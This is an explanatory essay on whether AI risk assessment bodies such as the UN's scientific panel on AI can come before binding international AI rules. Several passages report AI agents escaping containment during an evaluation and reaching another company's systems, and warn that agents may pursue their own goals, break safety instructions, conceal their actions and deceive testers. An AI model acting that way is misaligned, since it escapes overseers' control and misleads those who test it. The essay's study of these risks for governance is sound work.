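# Whether an AI risk assessment body can come before binding AI rules

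## What an assessment body does and what it needs from the law

An AI risk assessment body is a standing group of experts that gathers and judges evidence about what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause, and reports its findings to governments. It has no power to set or enforce rules. The UN General Assembly created the first global body of this kind in August 2025. No international AI treaty was in force then, and none is now, so international assessment began before binding international rules. Some people who work on AI governance think this order makes sense because states will accept binding duties only after they agree on the facts. Others think a body without legal backing will get too little information, and report too late, to be of much use.

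The dispute is largely about time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the body the Assembly created (the UN Panel from here on), wrote in its preliminary report that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because any rules they make now will rest on limited science, while holding out for firmer proof could leave them unable to prevent the harm. Governments that negotiate a treaty before any assessment have to rely on whatever information AI developers volunteer. But if they hold off on the treaty until the assessment is done, developers go on building in the meantime under national law, or under none. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told governments "do not wait" when he launched the report in July 2026 (UN News, 2026).

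### Summarising, testing and verifying

Some of the disagreement seems to come from people using "assessment" for different jobs. An incident that OpenAI disclosed from July 2026 illustrates the differences. During an evaluation at the company, AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the UN Panel counted the escape among the "clearest real-world warnings" so far of how people could lose control of AI systems. An outside body could respond by collecting the published accounts and explaining what they show. It could also try to obtain the logs, question the engineers and run the model again. Or it could rule on whether OpenAI had broken a duty to contain its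 systems.

Summarising published evidence requires very little from the law. The body needs a mandate, competent experts and enough money to meet. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the UN Panel such a mandate. The Panel issues assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research", outside the military domain, and the resolution contains nothing about testing models, demanding documents or visiting laboratories. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel adds that it "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". But a summary can be no better than the evidence behind it, as the Panel's members acknowledged. They wrote that some disclosures are mandatory, but government experts mainly get the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

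To test a system or investigate an incident, an assessment body needs access to the model, the logs and the people who were there, all of which are in someone else's hands. The developer can agree to give access, on terms that it sets and may later withdraw, or a government with authority over the developer can compel it. An international body has no such authority of its own and must get it from states. How much access the developer must give depends on the test. Anyone with an account can question a public model. But some methods train a classifier (a small program that sorts cases into categories) on the activity inside the model, for instance to judge whether the model is being honest, and outsiders can use these on a closed model only if its developer gives them access. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN Panel, has asked for more than his own panel has. Xinhua's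 *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that, at the UN Security Council in September 2026, he called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them.

Verification means checking whether a party keeps an obligation, so the obligation has to exist first. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals for treaties and similar agreements. Most would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Because states have not chosen a threshold, an inspector with full access to a data centre could measure a training run exactly and still be unable to say whether it complied.

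Rules about what a model can do are even harder to verify than rules about how much computation went into it. Rewording a test can change a model's score considerably, as Scholefield and colleagues point out, and in 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute warned that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since a model that answers biology questions well may be no help to a novice trying to build a weapon. A verifier would therefore have little basis for checking compliance with a treaty that simply banned "dangerous models". The treaty would have to name the test and the score, or at least say who chooses them.

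Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, including Bengio, made a similar distinction in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), two years before the UN Panel existed. They classed building consensus on risks as a scientific function that an international institution might perform, and monitoring compliance as a function of rulemaking and enforcement. They also expected different types of institution to face different obstacles. A consensus body would struggle with politicisation and limited scientific knowledge, a joint safety research project would struggle to get access to models, and an organisation that sets and monitors standards would struggle to persuade states to take part.

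If this division is right, whether an assessment body can come before binding rules depends on the job. Summaries can come first, since the UN Panel has already published one, but verification in the strict sense cannot. The disagreement is about testing and investigation, where a body might get a lot of information by consent, or might get only what developers are happy to show.

### How states create an international body

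Governments have four usual routes to setting up an assessment body. Only the treaty route needs ratification, the step by which a state formally accepts a treaty under its own constitutional procedures.

The UN General Assembly can set up a body inside the UN by resolution, without any parliament's approval. It created the UN Panel this way, and the Panel published its first report eleven months after the resolution. The Assembly can also end the Panel, and the resolution leaves open whether the Panel will continue, pending a review in 2027.

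Existing agencies can also set up a body within their own remits. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and it is the usual model for proposed AI panels. On a smaller scale, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications standards, launched a focus group on trust and identity for AI agents in July 2026, with the backing of 54 governments.

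Leaders can create a body by declaring it at a summit, as the G7 countries did in 1989 with the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former chief of staff at the OECD, cites the task force as evidence that governments can move fast when they want to. The task force also fits the scheme above poorly, because it reviews how well countries comply with standards that no treaty imposes on them. Its leverage comes from publicly listing the countries that fall short, which makes banks wary of dealing with them. It is unclear whether the states that host AI developers would feel comparable pressure.

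The treaty route is slower. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being in 1957, once enough states had ratified its statute. But a treaty can oblige states to admit inspectors, which a General Assembly resolution or a summit declaration cannot do. A treaty can also create institutions that exist only on paper. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has a convention on AI that provides for a Conference of the Parties to interpret the text and follow how states carry it out. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that the conference cannot begin work until the convention enters into force.

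### What "binding" means, and what binds AI developers now

A binding obligation is a duty that a state or company must meet under international or domestic law. A pledge is not a binding obligation, even if its maker calls it one. According to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, technology companies agreed at the White House in September 2026 to monitor their models internally and to accept outside auditors, and President Trump described the pledges as "morally binding". Auditors can check whether a company keeps such a pledge, but the company has no legal duty to keep it and can change its terms.

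Signing a treaty creates only a limited legal duty. Portfolio explains that, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The full duties begin only when the state has ratified the treaty and it is in force. General Assembly resolutions do not normally bind states' conduct, even when they create a body inside the UN.

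Some AI developers already have binding duties under domestic or regional law. The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models and classes those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing "systemic risk". California has a law on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Both laws require some disclosure. The US federal process is voluntary, but the government can act forcefully in individual cases. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, according to Biometric Update, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

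There is much less at the international level. The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists twenty states and the EU as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. As of September 2026 the convention had not entered into force. Even if it does, it might not change much for frontier developers. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects its exemptions for most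 private-sector activity to limit its effect. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply it to private actors anyway, in the EU's case mainly through the AI Act.

No global treaty limits frontier AI. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and procedures first and leaves specific limits to later protocols. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reported that he thought it too late to ask for a pause in development but still saw a use for institutions that set safeguards and standards. He pointed to the ITU for technical standards and the IAEA for verification, which fits the view that these are separate jobs. A few days earlier, 22 leaders had signed a call for mandatory testing before release, which also asked states to explore an international institution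 that could enable verification. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not sign. In November, The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reported that Guterres was still asking states to set up a multilateral framework with independent oversight by the following year.

### Where the positions part

Some would assess AI risks before adopting binding rules. According to Minkara (2026), the advisory body whose work led to the UN Panel spent nearly a year studying the gaps in international discussion of AI and concluded that the discussion needed a scientifically grounded factual basis.

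Others want binding rules before an assessment body, or at least at the same time. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with a computation threshold, mandatory audits above it, and a network of national AI safety institutes with authority to pause development. Under that plan, assessors would get their access from the treaty.

The remaining position is that there should be no global panel at all, and some who hold it would prefer a body that writes technical standards. The US government has objected on grounds of sovereignty. The Inquirer quoted a US representative as saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". The representative explained that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies.

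Part of this is a quarrel about who should hold power, which evidence will not settle. But the camps also make different assumptions on four questions of fact:

- Did earlier assessment bodies lead to binding treaties? The case for assessing first leans heavily on the belief that they did.
- How fast does an AI assessment go out of date? If findings expire before diplomats can use them, an annual report is a poor foundation for a treaty.
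- Can a body without legal powers see the evidence it needs? If consent gets assessors most of the way, the case for putting binding rules first loses much of its force.
- Do governments act on the findings? A panel whose reports change nothing would give comfort both to those who want law first and to those who want no panel.

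## The assessment bodies set up so far without a treaty

Two bodies set up without a treaty already assess AI risks for many governments. At a summit in 2023, the UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The UN Panel followed in 2025. Both were fairly easy to set up by diplomatic standards, seemingly in part because states asked so little of them.

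### The International AI Safety Report

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and announced there that Yoshua Bengio would chair a report on the safety of advanced AI. According to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel*, an interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The report's only legal basis is the summit announcement and one government's commission.

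About a hundred researchers write the report. The UK government pays for the secretariat, which sits in its AI Security Institute. Other governments take part through an advisory panel, whose members are nominated by 30 of the countries invited to Bletchley and by the European Union and the United Nations. The panel advises Bengio and comments on drafts, but he and the writers decide what the text says.

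A yearly report soon proved too slow for the subject, so the team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, followed in February 2026. At a session on the report that month, Bengio named the rise of AI agents as a key emerging risk. According to Digital Watch's summary, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he said agents can now work for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with one another, which reduces human oversight.

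The arrangement was quick to set up because it depended on one willing government, but the UK could presumably end the report by withdrawing its money. Most countries also have no nominee on the advisory panel, because they were not invited to Bletchley.

### How the UN Panel came about

The UN also started in 2023 but took much longer. Secretary-General António Guterres convened a temporary advisory body on AI that year. Its final report in 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. Governments committed to creating both in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, but left their design for later.

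Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the design, a process that The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) called "arduous". According to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, states held their first consultation on 17 January 2025, received a first draft on 19 March, and by 12 May were reading the draft for the fifth time. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August.

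The United Nations calendar therefore covers only part of the seven months that the talks took.

Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the main dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to be able to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence on the Panel's work. Protecting the Panel from technology companies had much wider support. States also wanted to limit UN agencies, which compete for mandates and donors' money, to administrative and logistical support. Governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and, in Oweke's account, adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency".

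The resolution passed without a vote. The United States could have forced one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that it did so at the same meeting on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States. It waited until 12 February 2026, when the Assembly was appointing the Panel's members, to ask for a recorded vote, and it opposed the list on grounds of sovereignty.

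The United Nations General Assembly appointed its Artificial Intelligence Panel by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* lists the United States and Paraguay as voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine as abstaining, so 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. Russia, China and the European allies of the United States voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert, whose links with state institutions it considered a possible conflict of interest.

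The vote shows one advantage of doing without a treaty. A state that dislikes a treaty can stay out, and if the most important AI companies are based there, the treaty loses much of its value. The Assembly did not need any particular state's consent to appoint 40 experts, and the Panel began work three weeks later.

### Members, money and staff

An open call in September and October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres then had to recommend 40 members, considering both their expertise in AI and related fields and the balance of disciplines, regions and sexes. The UN General Assembly had barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. Candidates had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so.

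The Panel has 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most the rules allow, although the United States led the opposition. Members serve in a personal capacity until 11 February 2029, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

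Oweke doubts that the Panel can be fully independent of industry, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. The worry is reasonable, but a panel with nobody from industry would know less about how companies build and test these systems, and four members are too few to approve a text on their own.

The Assembly gave the Panel no new budget. It asked Guterres to find staff "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. The preliminary report says the Panel could not have done its work without support from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic funder. This is insecure funding for a standing body, since any of the four could stop giving.

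The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, which includes people from the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the preliminary report. They answered to the Panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters. The United Nations says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings need no UN approval.

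### What the Panel may say

The Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording close to the IPCC's. So the Panel's members can report that safety protections fail more often in some languages than others, but they should not tell governments to ban the models concerned.

When the co-chairs launched the preliminary report, a journalist asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before their release. According to the United Nations transcript of the briefing, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the Panel's ability to provide evidence. Ressa argued that leaving them out makes the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". She added that the prescribing would happen at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that the Assembly created in the same resolution as the Panel.

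That seems optimistic about the Dialogue, which meets for up to two days a year, has no regulatory powers and ends in a summary by its co-chairs. The resolution does provide one modest way for findings to lead to agreement. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, are to consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. These understandings would not be binding, though negotiators might later build on them.

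It is also hard to keep evidence separate from advice. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made three mild policy judgements that many readers will agree with. It wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, argued that banning minors from all generative AI would conflict with beneficial uses in education and healthcare, and called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuing talks between developers, states and scientists.

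The exclusion of military AI applies to both the Dialogue and the Panel, and it kept autonomous weapons out of the preliminary report. The members interpreted this as also excluding the malicious military use of chemical and biological technologies, though they can still consider what a terrorist group might do with them. This division is awkward for AI because a model that finds flaws in a power company's software is useful to both criminals and armies. The exclusion also means that the Panel cannot supply the factual basis for an agreement on military AI.

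### How the members reach agreement

The resolution contains no procedure for settling disagreements among the 40 members, who come from 37 countries. After the appointment vote, the UK's representative urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement.

In two older bodies, the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, a plenary of all member states sets the rules of procedure. Governments also help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. Oweke puts the resulting assessment cycles at six to seven years for the IPCC and three for IPBES. The UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out their own rules, and no government approves the Panel's text.

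The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it. At the launch, Ressa described a stricter standard, calling the contents "the minimum we all agree on". She explained that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. Ressa also described the report as the floor of the members' concern, not the ceiling. Under either standard, the process probably favours cautious claims.

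The UN Panel publishes its reports without government approval, which makes it much faster but may also make its findings easier for governments to reject. A government that has approved a summary will find it awkward to reject the findings later.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Summit announcement and UK government commission, 2023 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, 2025 |
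| Members | A chair and about 100 writers, with advisers from 30 countries, the EU and the UN | 40 experts with three-year terms |
| Scope | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain |
| Frequency | Full editions in 2025 and 2026, with two shorter updates between them | One report a year, plus thematic briefs |
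| Who approves the text | The chair and the writers | The members, by broad consensus |

The two bodies are less separate than the table suggests. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. The Panel's preliminary report also cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report for two of its central points, the evidence dilemma and the dependence of safety assurance on developers' goodwill. A government should therefore not count agreement between the two as two independent confirmations. The UN Panel's main addition so far is probably its membership, which gives countries that had no part in the Bletchley process a reason to take the findings seriously.

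### What the Panel has published

The UN had planned for the Panel to present its first annual report in Geneva in July 2026. This left the members only about three months from their first meeting, during which they met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Ressa estimated that the writing took about a month and a half. On 1 July they released a preliminary report with figures through May. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised its first comprehensive report for 2027, to be presented at the second Global Dialogue in New York that May.

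Between annual reports, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can issue thematic briefs, which are short reports on one urgent matter. The first, published on 21 September 2026, examined the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems about two months earlier. In the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio explained that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

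The Panel's immediate lesson from the incident was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If so, better cybersecurity would help, but future agents might understand the safeguards and plan around them. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not find their uncertainty about it reassuring.

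They published this brief as an "advance unedited version", in time for the gathering of world leaders at the General Assembly. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. That may be acceptable in exchange for finishing in two months, but it would give a government that wanted to dispute the brief an easy objection.

The second brief, on AI capacity-building, appeared in November. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* is dated 20 November, while Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the release on 22 November, a day before a summit on AI safety in Barbados. The Panel found that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models by using existing systems, adapting openly available models, or developing narrower ones for particular tasks. Funding is scarcest for local data, although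 data can be reused more widely than the other investments. The Panel also warned that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. No later brief appears to have come out by early December.

Neither subject was among the examples of future briefs the members had given in July, which included the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The members could change their plans without asking governments, which an IPCC author could not easily do. Politics may still have some influence on the choice of subjects. China's representative had urged the Panel in February to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and developing countries had long asked for the same.

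### What the preliminary report found

The members' central finding is that AI capabilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Meanwhile, testing has become less reliable, because models may have memorised the answers, may recognise that they are being tested, and can deceive their testers. The members found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. They also described the industry as very concentrated. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%, and private companies produced 91% of that year's notable models. AI's benefits are real but depend on the services around the technology. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people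 for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved patients' sight because a care network was already there to treat them.

The Panel acknowledged that it could not tell whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies. The evidence on jobs is mixed. One study found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young US workers in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological weapons, but the Panel considered the extent of the risk poorly understood.

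The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from legislation to voluntary commitments by companies, and found little evidence of how well they work in practice. This is the most important gap in the evidence for anyone who hopes that assessment will lead to binding rules. The Panel can already give treaty negotiators a shared account of many of the risks, but it cannot yet tell them which obligations would reduce them.

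## The case for assessing first and binding later

Supporters of assessing first expect each stage to make the next one easier. In their view, states will accept a body without rule-making power because it commits them to little, and its reports will give them common terms and facts. Officials who work on the reports will learn the subject and get to know their counterparts in rival states. When treaty talks begin, negotiators will have measurements to write into the text. Different people made different parts of this argument between 2023 and 2025, and some parts are better supported than others.

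### A body that asks little of states

*We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), published shortly before the Bletchley summit, argues that politicians need to know what they are regulating before they can do it properly. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google. They wrote that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what AI is, how fast it is developing and where the worst risks lie. They proposed an International Panel on AI Safety that, like the IPCC, would gather existing research and do none of its own, so they expected it to be cheap to run.

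Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published design principles for the panel in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. The group included Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They wanted the panel to begin purely as a fact-finding exercise and to avoid acquiring any regulatory or policymaking authority. They thought that if it succeeded, it "could pave the way for further cooperation".

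They justified the panel's lack of authority as a way to keep it out of politics, and did not mention sovereignty. But the lack of authority would also protect sovereignty, since a state that takes part in such a panel keeps every decision it had before. Ho and colleagues observed that the more intrusive compliance monitoring is, the harder states may find it to agree on. A panel that monitors nobody ought therefore to be about as easy to agree on as an international body can be.

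The UN Panel, which states created without a vote, mostly supports this, although the later US objection shows that even a body with no powers can be more than some governments will accept. Some suspicion of the 2023 proposals is also reasonable, because people who run AI companies have an obvious interest in a panel that cannot regulate them. But Suleyman and Schmidt did want companies to disclose more, and they argued that a trusted panel would create expectations about sharing information "even before legal mechanisms come into play".

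### Common terms and facts

Suleyman and colleagues wanted the panel to rely on commonly agreed metrics and to help produce them where none existed. Ho and colleagues explained more fully why this might lead to action. In 2023 even experts disagreed widely about the risks of advanced AI and had no accepted account of how the technology would develop. States may have to act on some risks before any harm appears, which is difficult if they cannot agree on what to expect.

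The Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues envisaged might start by writing a conceptual framework, as IPBES did for biodiversity, so that researchers from different fields could combine their work. Consensus on the risks could then give states a shared wish to reduce them. Ho and colleagues also thought such agreement might help persuade states to join an organisation that sets and monitors standards. This is the most direct link between assessment and rules in any of these proposals.

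They were not very confident that the commission would get that far. They thought it worthwhile in most circumstances but warned that it might fail to reach consensus, especially if it aimed for broad political representation. It would also have far less research to work with than the IPCC, whose latest assessment at the time had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers.

A body can also summarise the evidence well without producing agreement. Bommasani (2025) treats these as separate tasks in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. Writing before the UN created its Panel, Bommasani considered the International AI Safety Report the best available synthesis of the evidence but found no established way for AI scientists to form a consensus on policy questions. Negotiators can build on an agreed finding, but when they have a fair summary of a disagreement, each delegation can pick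 the side it prefers. The UN Panel has since published agreed findings, though it limited them to what its 40 members could accept.

### Officials who know the subject and one another

The argument about officials comes mainly from *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which drew on a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and an Oxford research group. The paper describes a shared, science-based picture of reality as an "important first step toward collective action", but acknowledges that it does not guarantee cooperation.

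Pouget and colleagues recommended two separate reports. The UN would produce one over a cycle of several years, covering a wide range of AI issues, with governments closely involved in writing it. Independent scientists would produce the other at least once a year, on the risks of advanced AI only, with a permanent home outside the UN. Pouget and colleagues expected the UN process to be slow and less independent. But they thought governments would gain something from the negotiation itself, because officials who have argued over a text build relationships, become more willing to act, and use what they have learned in other international talks and in policymaking at home.

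The two existing bodies report about once a year and don't need governments to approve their text, so neither works like the slow report. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a purely scientist-led process at the UN because they thought it could dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving member states. The nearest precedent they discussed is the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation. Governments give that committee data and review its drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this worked because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions, conditions that don't hold for AI.

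The present arrangements lend little support to the claim that assessment trains officials and brings rivals together. They give officials much less contact with the drafting, and with one another, than Pouget and colleagues had in mind.

### Measurements for a treaty

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), from the same Oxford group, came closest to describing what negotiators might get from a panel. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written while states were negotiating the UN resolution, they proposed four working groups. One would produce an agreed definition of risk and possible thresholds for evaluating what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. The definition would include malicious use, loss of control and malfunction.

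Negotiators could use these thresholds in a treaty, although Morse and colleagues did not propose this. Existing treaty proposals set computation thresholds that differ by a factor of ten thousand. Without an agreed measure, delegations would have to settle the science and the politics at the same time, and could present an objection to one as an objection to the other. A panel could at least tell them what models trained above and below each threshold can do. The UN Panel has to remain "non-prescriptive", however, so it probably could not recommend a threshold.

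### Why governments accept some assessments and ignore others

All of this depends on governments taking the findings seriously. David Cash, Ronald Mitchell and colleagues, who studied how environmental assessments influence policy, concluded in the early 2000s that an assessment's intended audience must see it as salient, credible and legitimate. An assessment is salient if it bears on decisions the audience faces, credible if it rests on adequate evidence and sound reasoning, and legitimate if the process was unbiased and took account of people with different interests and values. Audiences can judge the same report differently. For example, scientists may find it credible while a government that had no part in it considers it illegitimate.

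Improving one of these qualities often damages another. Pouget and colleagues gave several examples from AI. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes a report more credible, but it excludes the most recent data, which companies hold, and so makes the report less useful to officials dealing with current models. Including more countries adds legitimacy but takes time. Governments that help to draft a report are more likely to accept it, but they may also weaken it, and critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. The two-report design was meant to avoid these trade-offs by dividing the work between the reports.

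Morse and colleagues tried to balance the same demands within one body. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government would write the annual report, and a council of 40 member states would approve it. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, so no single government could remove a finding. This seems a sensible compromise, and it would have been much faster than seeking consensus among all governments.

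States' first draft, in March 2025, paired 20 experts with an elected advisory committee of 40 people. The final resolution dropped the committee and did not replace it with a council of governments. This choice probably favours credibility with scientists over legitimacy with governments. According to Oweke, such a body risks producing findings that are irrelevant to policymakers if it is completely isolated from governments.

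### Does knowing more make agreement easier?

Even if governments believe an assessment, they might not find it easier to agree. *Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) describes a long disagreement among scholars of environmental treaties about whether resolving uncertainty helps countries cooperate. Some expect countries to cooperate only after they have resolved most of the uncertainty. Others think countries negotiate more freely before they know whether they will win or lose. Economists have tested both ideas, mostly with climate change in mind.

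The best evidence for assessing first comes from laboratory games. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups contribute to a common effort to avoid a catastrophe. Players cooperated just as well when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure how much they had to contribute to prevent it.

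Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty it takes to cause the collapse. They put 500 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap poker chips, at €0.10 each, and up to ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell below a threshold, every member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, which they could not reach with cheap chips alone. The others knew only that a computer would draw it at random from a range centred on 150. Students announced pledges before they contributed, but the pledges were not binding.

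Whether a selfish player should buy an expensive chip depends on the width of the range. The chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, a net cost of €0.95. If the range is *R* chips wide, each additional chip within it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1/*R*, which is worth €15/*R* to the buyer. The chip is therefore worth buying only if *R* is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. If the range is narrower than that, a player who expects the others to do their share does best by doing the same, so the group mainly needs trust, but if it is wider, each player does better by leaving the expensive chips to the others.

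The students behaved much as the calculation predicts:

| Threshold, in chips | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 condition, the six groups that did not make certain of avoiding the catastrophe still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. These results support the case for assessment, because better measurement changed what people did and made their promises more reliable. But the improvement was abrupt. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 would be a great scientific achievement, yet no group in the 20-chip condition avoided the catastrophe.

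The one-round game could not capture how the science improves while real negotiations go on. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people in Australia played a similar game in groups of six over ten rounds. Most groups began knowing only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of them unexpectedly received a narrower range. Learning that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 did not help, as these groups had a 38% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42% for groups that received no news. Learning that it lay between $108 and $132 raised the chance to 61%. Groups that knew from the start that the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance.

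With only ten groups in each condition, the rise from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant, although contributions did rise significantly after the news. Most of the groups with the narrow range also accepted some risk. They could have made themselves completely safe for $22 each, about $2 more than they typically spent, but only two of the ten groups did.

An AI panel probably could not deliver this kind of precision. Nobody knows whether there is a definite level of capability beyond which people lose control of AI systems, let alone where that level is to within 10%. A panel might be able to give odds, but earlier experiments reviewed in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* had mixed results on whether groups do better with known odds than with unknown ones.

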